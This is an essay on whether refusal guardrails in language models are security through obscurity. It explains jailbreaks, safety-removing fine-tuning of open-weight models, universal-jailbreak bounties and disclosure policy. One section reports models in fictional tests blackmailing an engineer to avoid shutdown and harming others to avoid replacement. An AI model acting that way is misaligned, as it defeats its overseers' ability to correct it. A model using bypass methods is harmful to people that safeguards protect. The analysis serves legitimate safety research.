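# Are refusal guardrails security through obscurity, and what would principled alternatives be?

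## What is security through obscurity, and which AI protections might it describe?

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a protection works. Security engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism, because such a protection fails once attackers learn how it works. The criticism may also apply to refusal guardrails on large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. These models learn to write from a huge amount of text, and some of what they learn is dangerous, such as how to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore add a refusal guardrail, which is training that makes a model decline certain requests it could otherwise answer. The knowledge usually stays in the model, which raises the worry that a guardrail works only until somebody finds a way past it, and that developers would do better to remove the knowledge, never teach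 it, or control who may use it.

How far the worry is justified depends on the objection to obscurity, which comes from military ciphers and is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests.

### The enemy knows the system

In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, published *La cryptographie militaire*, an article on ciphers, in a French military journal. He argued that almost any ingenious trick will do for a few letters between a few people, but that a cipher army commanders will use indefinitely has to meet six requirements. The second and most famous is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. By secrecy he meant that of the material part of the system, such as its tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, and not that of the key. He worried less about traitors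 than about too many people carrying the secret, since any engagement in which one of them took part might give it away. He considered this reason enough to condemn the code dictionary that the French army was then using. He thought the war ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

His third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, the preface to an English reprint, remark that people often forget the part about changing it. But the second requirement makes little sense without the third, because some secret has to remain, and it should be one that its owner can lose without serious harm. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, reads the two requirements together as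 a rule that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each is a possible point of failure.

Kerckhoffs's principle, in its modern form, is that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designers can follow the principle and still keep a design secret, as long as the system's security doesn't depend on that secrecy.

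The American mathematician Claude Shannon gave the idea its best-known wording in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*: "We shall assume that the enemy knows the system being used." Cryptographers call this assumption Shannon's maxim. Shannon granted that a real codebreaker often does not know the system, but he considered the assumption safe because it is pessimistic. He also thought it realistic in the long run, since the owner of a system must expect others to find it out eventually.

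Shannon also defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which turns a message M into a cryptogram E. The key is the number i that picks one of them, so that E = TᵢM, and the receiver, who also has i, reverses the transformation. The enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not i, so the secrecy comes entirely from the enemy's uncertainty about which transformation the sender used. Shannon called a system with only one transformation degenerate and pointed out that it has no secrecy, because the enemy and the receiver have the same information. A protection that relies on a secret design likewise has no secrecy once the design is known.

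Shannon wrote that if the enemy is unsure which system is in use, the choice of system can be counted as part of the key. It will often be a small part, since a codebreaker who knows the cipher is one of three types has only three types to try, whereas a cipher that swaps each letter for another has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. The computer scientist Ed Felten added another reason for preferring keys in a comment on *Security Through Obscurity*, a 2008 essay from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. One can calculate the odds that an adversary will guess a random key, but not the odds that he will guess the algorithm.

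### A latch, a key and a fault

People who argue about obscurity often fail to distinguish between a secret design, a secret key and an undiscovered flaw. A door can illustrate the differences.

Suppose a storeroom door has no lock and opens when someone presses a particular panel, which only the owner knows about. This hidden latch is a secret design, and a burglar who learns of it can open the door as easily as the owner can. Now suppose the door has an ordinary lock instead, of a make that anyone can buy and take apart. A burglar who knows how the lock works still needs the pattern of cuts on one particular key. Finally, suppose the frame has warped, so that a shove near the hinges springs the bolt. The warp is an undiscovered flaw, secret only because nobody, including the owner, has noticed it.

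The three cases differ in how the owner can recover. An owner who loses the key can fit a new cylinder and be as safe as before, apart from anything already stolen, because the old pattern of cuts was arbitrary and another works equally well. An owner whose latch has become common knowledge needs a different kind of door, and so does everyone else if the builder fitted the same latch in ten thousand houses. CERIAS calls such a mechanism "brittle", a word it takes from the security writer Bruce Schneier, because it offers little or no protection after discovery and can't be repaired. Worse, an attacker who finds the secret can keep quiet and go on using it. Changing the key wouldn't help with a warped frame, but the owner can mend the frame and keep both lock and key once he knows about the problem.

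A secret works as a key if its owner can easily replace it after it leaks, whatever the owner calls it. If the owner of a hidden latch could easily move it to any one of a million panels, its position would be a good key. More often, something called a key is hard to replace. *CWE-656*, the entry on reliance on obscurity in the research organisation MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes among its examples cryptographic keys written into the program itself. Such a key works like a fixed hidden latch, because every customer holds a copy and replacing it means replacing the program.

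The term "security through obscurity" is hardest to apply to undiscovered flaws. CERIAS counts them as obscurity too, and observes that in this sense most current systems have security through obscurity "and it works", because a hole that nobody has found does no harm yet. But if having an undiscovered flaw is enough, the criticism applies to nearly every lock and can't distinguish good locks from bad. The criticism is more useful if it means that the owner planned to depend on ignorance, or had nothing else to depend on. Much of the argument about refusal guardrails is over whether finding a way round one is like learning a secret the protection relied on or like discovering an unnoticed flaw.

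### Obscurity as a layer, and the price of getting in

Hiding how a system works can still be reasonable if the system also has strong protections. MITRE accepts obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth" because it makes more work for an attacker, and calls it a significant risk only when it is the primary means of protection. Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system. The *Guide to General Server Security* from NIST, the US standards agency, recommends both such layers and open design, the principle that security should not depend on keeping the implementation secret.

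The principle goes back to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, excerpted in Levchenko's computer security course material, *CSE 127* (2017). Saltzer and Schroeder wanted mechanisms to depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than attackers' ignorance. They added in a footnote that not everyone fully accepted open design, especially people used to military security. Even the doubters generally agreed that a mechanism should not depend on ignorance, but they also wanted to keep its design secret to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. The objection is therefore to relying on secrecy, which hardly anyone defends.

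Security engineers call the time, money and skill needed to defeat a protection its work factor. NIST's rule of thumb is that breaking in should take more work than the attacker would gain from it, so a protection can be worth having without being unbreakable. Engineers have to estimate this work directly rather than count keys, because two ciphers with the same number of keys can take very different amounts of work to solve. In Shannon's example, the letter-swapping cipher has 4 × 10²⁶ keys, yet about thirty letters of intercepted English normally leave only one sensible solution, which is why such ciphers make good newspaper puzzles.

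Officers in Kerckhoffs's day were already arguing about work factor. Some held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because field orders are out of date by then, and that an army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs thought this plausible at first sight but wrong. Some messages stay valuable for longer, such as one from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. Changing the key is essential, but an army shouldn't count on being able to do so amid the disruptions of a long campaign. And once the enemy has solved one message, he can immediately read every other message in the same key.

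That last reply applies well beyond ciphers. An attack can take much less effort after the first attacker has worked out how to do it. A burglar may need a month to find the hidden latch, but his friends will need only a minute. A stolen key, by contrast, opens only one house. Any estimate of a protection's strength therefore needs a second figure for the effort an attack takes once the method is public.

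Testers of AI systems now use the first kind of measurement. The UK government's AI Security Institute times how long its staff need to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a government announcement from December 2025, safeguards were improving, but every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

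### The safeguards on a language model

A safeguard, in the sense that matters here, is any measure against the misuse of a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on technical safeguards, groups them by the stage at which developers apply them: while training the model, while building it into a product, and after release. The main ones are these:

- Refusal training makes the model itself decline certain requests, through further training after it has learned from its main body of text.
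- Input and output filters are separate checks on what the user sends and what the model returns, and they block whatever looks dangerous.
- Monitoring and account bans allow the developer to notice suspicious use and shut out the people responsible.
- Unlearning alters a trained model so that it loses, or appears to lose, chosen knowledge.
- Data filtering takes chosen material out of the training text before the model learns from it.
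- Access control gives a capability only to users who are authorised to have it.

Developers increasingly combine several of these protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that put input filters, output filters and other monitors around a safety-trained model. It treats defence in depth as a core principle of managing risk, but reports that attackers still succeed at a high rate, although developers have made real progress.

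MITRE advises designers to ask whether knowledge of their code or design is enough to break it, and this test works fairly well for the protections listed above. Access control passes most easily because it can rest on a key, such as a password or other credential. Data filtering has no key, but if the filtering was thorough, the model lacks the filtered information, and an attacker gains nothing from knowing how the filtering was done. Whether unlearning passes depends on whether the developer removed the information or only blocked access to it. Monitoring works partly by making attempts risky, and it may benefit from keeping its rules private.

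That leaves refusal training and the filters, which are the most likely to count as security through obscurity. The harmful knowledge is still in the model, and legitimate users have no secret key that attackers lack, since both simply ask for what they want. But the lack of a key doesn't settle the question, because screening requests by their content can, if done well, still be useful after people learn how it works.

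### Hosted and open-weight models

How much an attacker can do depends heavily on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users can only send requests and receive replies. An attacker can reword a request, try again or open another account, but the developer can monitor all of this. The attacker cannot switch off the filters or look inside the model, while the developer can ban the account, tighten a filter or replace the model overnight.

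Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them and alter them. An attacker can make as many attempts as they like unobserved, run the model without any filter, and change it by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. The developer cannot ban the attacker or recall the weights. Of the six safeguards, only those that act on the weights themselves (refusal training, unlearning and data filtering) come with the download. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system applies here, as does Kerckhoffs's second requirement, since attackers can obtain the model as soon as it is released.

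A useful measure of safeguards on such models is tamper resistance, or how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands before the blocked capability returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fundamental limits on how thoroughly anyone can safeguard or monitor an open-weight model. Developers have published little about what they try. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a survey of what they report, found paragraph-length descriptions relevant to data filtering for only three of the language models it examined: gpt-oss, Nemotron-Nano and Phi-4. Some of those passages dealt with later safety training instead. None of the models' documentation mentioned training meant to resist tampering.

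If somebody steals the weights of a hosted model, it effectively becomes an open-weight model for the thief. The developer can't then change the stolen secret the way it could change a stolen key.

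## What does refusal training change in a model?

A model gets its refusal guardrail late in training, after it has learned most of what it knows. Whether the guardrail only hides that knowledge depends on how the later training changes the weights.

### From raw text to refusals

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds the model a large body of text and adjusts its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To predict chemistry papers well, the model has to learn some chemistry. It learns about dangerous subjects in the same way, unless the developer has filtered them out of the text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a dangerous question, it may continue with an answer, more questions or the rest of an imaginary forum thread.

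According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, the models were pretrained on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models. Anthropic then post-trained them with the aim of making each an assistant whose behaviour fits a written constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends and describes its own role in training as crucial. The process seems to have remained stable in version 5.2, released in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review of the new system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful differences in the card's training summary.

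Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with the responses the developer wants. To teach refusals, the developer pairs dangerous requests with refusals. The developer also includes harmless requests on related subjects, paired with proper answers, because otherwise the model may learn to avoid those subjects.

A demonstration shows one good response but not how much worse the alternatives are. Developers therefore also ask people (crowd workers, in Anthropic's case) or another model to compare responses and pick the better one. They use these comparisons to train a preference model, a separate model that scores responses. During reinforcement learning, the main model writes responses, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If the comparisons consistently favored refusing dangerous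 requests, those refusals will score well.

A later practice is to train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers. OpenAI's version is called deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the procedure. The developer sorts requests into categories and writes a safety policy for each. A "teacher" model with strong reasoning gets a request and the relevant policy, then writes out its reasoning and a response. The developer fine-tunes the "student" model on the reasoning and the response, so that it learns to work out which policy applies as well as what to answer. The teacher and student can be the same model.

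OpenAI's general policy document, the Model Spec, covers far more than refusals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that most of the Spec's rules are defaults, such as those on tone, which users and developers can change. A smaller set of hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, includes the boundaries on dangerous help. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values so that models can use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

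Anthropic also trains on documents about the policy. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training that combines synthetic documents about the constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. The documents resemble pretraining text more than conversations. The researchers found that models learned the content of the constitution better from this format than from chats, perhaps because models learn most of their facts from documents.

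### The reward and the penalty

The reinforcement learning stage has a standard mathematical form, which makes it easier to see what refusal training can and can't do. The developer wants responses with a high reward, but doesn't want the model to drift so far from its starting point that it loses its fluency or finds odd responses that fool the preference model. So the objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drift:

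maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the request, y is a response and r is its reward. The starting model gives each response a probability π₀(y | x), and the new model gives it π(y | x). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is zero if they are identical. The weight β sets how much drift costs. The best possible solution is

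π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β).

In an invented example, the starting model complies with a certain dangerous request with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4. Refusal earns 5 more reward than compliance, and β is 1. Compliance keeps its weight of 0.6, while the weight of refusal becomes 0.4 × e⁵, or about 59.4. The new probability of compliance is 0.6 / (0.6 + 59.4), or 1 percent.

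In the usual way of fitting a preference model, a gap of 5 means that raters would choose the refusal over the compliant answer more than 99 times in 100. Even so, no finite reward could reduce compliance to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. Among a million such requests, the model would still comply with about ten thousand. A smaller β would lower that number but allow more drift in everything else.

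Compliance after training also depends on the starting model. If that model had complied with probability 0.99 instead of 0.6, perhaps because of how the request was worded, the same reward gap would reduce that probability only to 0.4. And if the preference model failed to detect that a request was dangerous and scored both responses equally, training on that request wouldn't reduce compliance.

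The solution also shows why knowledge can survive. Suppose the original 0.6 consisted of an accurate answer with probability 0.45 and a mistaken one with probability 0.15, and that both earn the same low reward. After training, their probabilities are 0.0075 and 0.0025. The accurate answer is much rarer but still three times as likely as the mistaken one, so when the model does answer, it is as accurate as before.

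Real training only approximates this solution. Developers train for a limited number of steps on a sample of requests, and the same weights must handle every request. The reward is itself an estimate from a preference model. Developers also combine this stage with others, some of which have no such penalty. Moreover, the solution specifies only the model's output probabilities, not how the network produces them. A model could in principle reach the same probabilities by scrambling some knowledge and keeping the rest, so finding out what happens to the knowledge requires experiments.

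### A wrapper over old capabilities

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined what fine-tuning changes inside small models. To know exactly which capabilities a model had, they trained it on artificial strings of letters, with tasks such as counting how often a letter occurs. In one experiment, the model first learned to count a's, with hardly any practice on b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's in strings that always had exactly one more b than a, so it could get the right answer by counting a's as before and adding one.

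That seems to be roughly what it learned to do. After fine-tuning, it counted a's badly, as if it had lost the skill. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, it could count a's again and got worse at counting b's. They could also still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate layers with a linear probe. They called the small addition a "wrapper", meaning a local change on top of a capability that remains more or less intact.

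The researchers also retrained the models on the original task, counting a's. Models with little earlier practice on b's counted a's perfectly again after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had not previously learned to count a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, meaning larger adjustments at each step. Models that had practised both letters in pretraining recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps.

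Counting letters is very different from refusing dangerous requests. A second experiment, with small language models that wrote children's stories, was somewhat closer. Jain and colleagues trained the models to write stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them in several ways not to write twists. The most effective way cut twists to 12 percent of stories, the same as in a control model whose pretraining had included no twists. The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models and the control to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models wrote twists in 44 or 56 percent of stories, depending on the learning rate used in the earlier fine-tuning, and the control did so in 31 percent. After 3,000 steps the control had caught up, at 81 percent. So fine-tuning had not removed the skill of writing twists, but a small model without that skill could also learn it fairly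 quickly.

The result depends on fine-tuning with a low learning rate. Jain and colleagues followed common practice in using rates ten or a hundred times lower than in pretraining, and the higher of the two sometimes changed the underlying capability more. Their finding describes what fine-tuning tends to do and leaves open whether a method designed to destroy a capability, such as unlearning, could do better.

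Later work on larger models fits the wrapper picture but tests it less directly. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies in which several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, undid safeguards that developers had added after pretraining. If the safeguards had removed the capability, it would probably have taken much longer to return. But a quick return is evidence only about behaviour, and researchers would have to look inside the model to find out whether anything as small and local as 15 neurons was responsible.

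Newer post-training methods can change a model's behaviour broadly. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of training on constitutional documents carried over to situations quite unlike the documents and lasted through later reinforcement learning. Training that only affected a few kinds of request probably wouldn't do that. But this doesn't mean the training removed any knowledge, since the experiments tested how the models behaved and nobody was trying to make them forget anything. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* attributes unsafe behaviour in models with policy-based training to the underlying base model, which suggests that older tendencies can survive this training as well.

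Anthropic's products are good evidence that refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable, which is available to everyone, has strong extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply to use Mythos for work in those fields. Anthropic could hardly offer Mythos for biomedical research if post-training had erased the model's knowledge of biology. During development, Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, without any safeguards, for testing.

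### Why refusals miss cases

If the knowledge is still there, preventing its misuse depends on the model refusing whenever it should. *Jailbroken* (2023) proposed two general reasons why models sometimes fail to refuse: safety training competes with other things the model has learned to do, and it covers fewer situations than the model's capabilities do.

The competition arises because developers reward helpfulness as well as safety. In the invented example, suppose refusal still earns 5 for safety, but compliance earns 3 for following the user's instructions. The net advantage of refusing drops to 2, and the probability of compliance rises from 1 percent to 17 percent. The developer can't solve this by dropping the reward for helpfulness, because a model that doesn't follow instructions is useless.

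The two aims can diverge even within a single response. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests without the finished product's filters, a common failure was to decline the explicit request but then give related practical detail in a response meant to reduce harm. Anthropic graded these responses strictly, and many of them actively discouraged the user's plan, but they still partly helped with something they shouldn't have.

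Safety training leaves gaps because it covers far fewer situations than pretraining. Pretraining takes in a large part of what people have written, in many languages and formats, and the model becomes capable in all of them. Safety training includes only the situations somebody thought of, and the developer has to hope that the model will generalise from them. OpenAI concedes that no training process can cover everything that comes up in real use. It adds that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

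Anthropic ran into this with Claude 4. The model's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, which had been enough when people mainly used models that way. But Claude 4 could also work as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks, and in fictional tests of this kind it sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, rather than some part of the training that had encouraged this by mistake. In their view, where safety training hadn't prepared the model, it relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including expectations about how AIs behave in stories. These tests examined the model's own conduct rather than its refusals, but a refusal guardrail can have the same kind of gap.

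Training on more examples of the right behaviour doesn't necessarily close the gap. The team fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test, but misbehaviour only fell from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also explained the values behind the decision, it fell to about 3 percent. The most efficient training material was a set of chats, unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. This set worked as well as one 28 times its size that was modelled on the test.

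One explanation is that demonstrations don't fully specify which rule a model should learn. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a base model on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. After both copies were fine-tuned on identical chats about cheese, the first favoured affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The chats fitted both explanations, so the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised from. A set of refusals can likewise fit the intended rule and several worse ones, such as refusing whenever certain words appear.

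Li and colleagues then tested a similar combination on AI agents that could do harm to avoid being replaced. Training on documents and then demonstrations cut the misconduct rate from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on demonstrations with written reasoning, a method modelled on part of deliberative alignment, left the rate at 48 and 14 percent, though with enough data it caught up on one of the models. Better training can evidently narrow the gap in coverage a good deal, at least on the tests researchers have thought of.

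### Refusing too much

A model that refuses whenever certain words appear will also over-refuse, meaning it will decline harmless requests, often because they touch on a sensitive subject. This fails people who have good reasons to ask about poisons, viruses or software flaws. It also makes refusal rates hard to interpret on their own, since a model that refused everything would have a perfect safety score.

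Anthropic measures both errors, using harmful and harmless requests from the same 16 policy areas in seven languages. It tests each model alone, then with the standing instructions that its chat product, claude.ai, adds to every conversation. The tests leave out the separate filters, so they mostly reflect the model's own behaviour.

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, alone | With instructions | Over-refusals, alone | With instructions |
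|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

In all four models, the instructions reduced harmful responses and increased over-refusals, which is the trade-off one would expect from making a model more cautious. But Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 on both measures, with or without the instructions, so some models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

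The over-refusal rates are low, but they cover only requests that Anthropic had already classed as appropriate to answer, and real requests are often more ambiguous. The rates also exclude harmless requests that the filters block. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters a wider safety margin because the model was more capable, and accepted that they would still block some legitimate work.

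## Do refusal guardrails fail Kerckhoffs's test?

The argument that refusal guardrails are security through obscurity has three premises:

1. A protection is security through obscurity if it fails once attackers learn something that its owner can't replace like a key.
2. A refusal guardrail fails once attackers know certain inputs, namely those that get the model to answer a request it should decline.
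3. Those inputs are not a key.

Premises 2 and 3 are largely right. Premise 1 is too broad, and most of the disagreement starts there.

### What counts as relying on a secret

Premise 1 is right about the hidden latch and the ordinary lock. The latch offers no protection once burglars know where it is, while the owner of the lock can change the cylinder. But a good lock in a warped door frame would also fail under this premise, because a burglar who learns about the warp can get in and the warp is not a key. Nobody would accuse that owner of relying on secrecy. Nearly all software would fail too, since most large programs contain some mistake that would let in an attacker who knew about it.

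### Inputs that defeat a guardrail

There is good evidence that the right input can defeat a guardrail. The UK's AI Security Institute has found a way past every system it has tested, and developers plan for the possibility. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions in a fresh chat without setting off moderation. A team that needed several prompts could win only $10,000. The larger prize makes sense because a universal prompt is much easier to share and reuse.

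Still, such an input is less dependable than the combination to a safe. A model's responses are partly random, so the same words may succeed once and fail the next time. On a hosted model, the input must also get past separate filters, and the developer may notice and block it. When Anthropic introduced its next generation of filters, it reported a lower rate of successful attacks than any approach it had tested before, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

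With open-weight models, by contrast, the attacker doesn't need a special input. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), a review of how openness affects the security of language models, cites several studies in which researchers cheaply removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Anyone who has the model can remove the guardrail without discovering a secret, so "obscurity" is an odd name for this failure.

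### Why the inputs are not a key

The owner of a lock chooses the key, gives copies to the people who should have them, and can easily switch to another. But the developer of a guardrail didn't choose the inputs that defeat it and usually doesn't know what they are, and legitimate users don't need them. Nobody can calculate the odds of finding one, though they could for a random key. The nearest equivalent to changing the key is retraining the model, which changes the set of inputs that work. But the developer can't be sure that the old ones have all stopped working or that the new ones are any harder to find.

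Zingg and colleagues note that attacks developed with access to one model's weights can also work on other models, sometimes even unrelated ones. In *Locking it down*, research from the security company Sophos, Vörös compares reusable jailbreaks to an old weakness of passwords. Many organisations use the same few models almost unchanged, so an attacker can prepare a jailbreak once and use it against all of them, much as password thieves used precomputed tables of scrambled passwords. The remedy for passwords was a salt, a random value that a system mixes into each password before scrambling it, which makes a ready-made table useless.

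Vörös borrows the idea of password salting to propose "LLM salting", which makes each deployment of a model slightly different so that a jailbreak prepared for one doesn't work on the next. This would give refusals a replaceable part, but a salt isn't a key either. Systems commonly store salts next to the scrambled passwords, and a thief who steals both can still attack the passwords one at a time. Salting a model would likewise make an attack harder to reuse without necessarily making it harder to find.

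### A published design with unknown flaws

The strongest defence of refusal guardrails is that their design isn't secret. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution, and researchers have described the main training methods in detail. Anthropic has also published the general architecture of its filters. A lightweight probe reads the model's internal activity and screens all traffic. If an exchange looks suspicious, the probe passes it to a more powerful classifier, which examines both sides of the conversation. Together they add about 1 percent to the computation required. With open-weight models, anyone can inspect every weight that refusal training produces. A developer who relied on attackers not knowing how refusals work would be unlikely to release those weights.

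Neither attackers nor the developer knows which inputs will defeat the guardrail. A software company is in the same position when its program contains undiscovered bugs. On this view, finding a jailbreak is like noticing the warped frame, and the sensible response is to report and repair it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue along these lines in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several leading developers. They want AI companies to adopt the procedures that software companies use to handle reports of security flaws.

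The defence is right that the design is public, but that isn't enough to pass Kerckhoffs's test. He required that a system could fall into enemy hands without inconvenience, so it must also stay secure once its design is known.

Refusal training on an open-weight model clearly fails the test, because an attacker has the whole system and can easily remove the guardrail. Nothing about the guardrail is secret, so a protection can fail Kerckhoffs's test without being security through obscurity.

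The answer is less clear for a hosted model. Attackers know the general design but can't run the system in private, and the developer can change it at any time. The guardrail's security depends on whether the developer can find and fix flaws quickly enough to stay ahead of attackers.

### Can developers fix the flaws?

Zingg and colleagues doubt that language models can be repaired the way software can. Most software patches change only a few lines of code and reach users through app stores and automatic updates. Fine-tuning and unlearning can be used to try to repair a model, but they are unreliable and sometimes only hide the flaw better. The researchers think a developer can be certain of removing a flaw only by retraining the model from scratch, which costs too much to do after every report. Even then, the new model may have flaws of its own, because it generates new text, which can be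 unsafe even if the training data was clean.

AI companies have made much the same point. OpenAI's bug bounty page, quoted by TechTarget in 2023, excluded problems with model outputs because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed." According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google leaves jailbreaks out of its own programme for a similar reason, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines.

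The difficulty comes from the way models learn to refuse. Suppose that 1,000 wordings of a dangerous request get past a guardrail, and a tester reports one, which the developer adds to the training data. The model may learn to refuse only that wording, leaving 999 that still work, or it may learn to recognise what the wordings have in common, in which case perhaps 900 will stop working at once. The developer can only check which happened by trying more wordings. A programmer who finds a faulty line of code can usually see why it fails, and can sometimes show that her correction covers every input of that kind, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

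The contrast is easy to exaggerate, though. Software has recurring classes of flaws too. Programmers have made the same mistakes with computer memory for decades, and fixing one doesn't prevent the next. Zingg and colleagues themselves point out that bugs can go unnoticed for years even in public code.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's reason. They say a company can usually fix a jailbreak it knows about, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They don't say how often such fixes last.

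The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different repairs in mind. Zingg and colleagues mainly discuss changes to the model itself, and models that attackers can download. The filters around a hosted model are separate programs that the developer can update without changing the model. A filter update may miss related attacks, but it is quick and reaches every user at once.

No such update is possible for an open-weight model. People may run it offline and never hear about a new version, or they may have altered it so much that the update no longer fits. Incentives also differ. A flaw in ordinary software usually endangers whoever runs it, so that person has a reason to install the patch, and each installation leaves one fewer target. But someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack endangers other people, so they lack that reason to update. Those people remain at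 risk if the attacker keeps the old version, even if every honest user switches to a safer one.

On a hosted model, a refusal guardrail is closer to software with undiscovered bugs than to a mechanism that works only while it stays secret, as long as the developer keeps looking for flaws and fixing them. If the developer doesn't, and there is no other safeguard, it is fair to call the guardrail security through obscurity, because it protects only until somebody finds an input that gets past it.

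### What developers keep secret

Although the general design is public, AI companies keep many details secret. An attacker can read about Anthropic's filters but can't download them to practise against in private. Zingg and colleagues cite some evidence that access to a model's guardrails makes attacks more successful, so keeping these details secret probably has some value. This uses obscurity as an extra layer of defence, which even MITRE accepts.

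Another secret is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety problems in March and invited reports of outputs that reveal proprietary information related to reasoning. A model's reasoning could conceivably help an attacker by showing how the model evaluated a request. But OpenAI lists it with its other proprietary information, which suggests that the company is at least partly protecting it from competitors.

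The same programme excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI takes jailbreak reports through private campaigns for certain kinds of harm, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to join. Anthropic also has a restricted programme for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants in either company's programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's covers all prompts, responses, findings and communications, while Anthropic's forbids participants, without its express consent, to discuss even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The companies grade the severity of each report themselves, often by unpublished criteria.

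Safety reports leave gaps as well, such as the scant documentation of data filtering and tamper resistance in open-weight models.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it, and some people would use it to do serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, and they don't want researchers to publish the full prompts or the harmful responses. They object to secrecy with no time limit. In software security, researchers who found a flaw traditionally kept it from the public for a few months while the company fixed it, but could privately warn anyone else affected in the meantime. The AI companies' agreements have no end date, and they leave it unclear whether someone who reports a jailbreak to one developer may tell another whose model has the same weakness.

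Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the companies are also protecting their reputations. Developers like to say that their models withstood outside testing, and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. They may also fear lawsuits, since legal scholars have warned that a company's records of known risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. This doesn't establish the companies' motives, but it shows why they might prefer silence even when it doesn't make anyone safer. Keeping a working jailbreak secret denies it to attackers, but secrecy about the grading criteria or a jailbreak that no longer works mostly prevents outsiders from judging how good the safeguards are.

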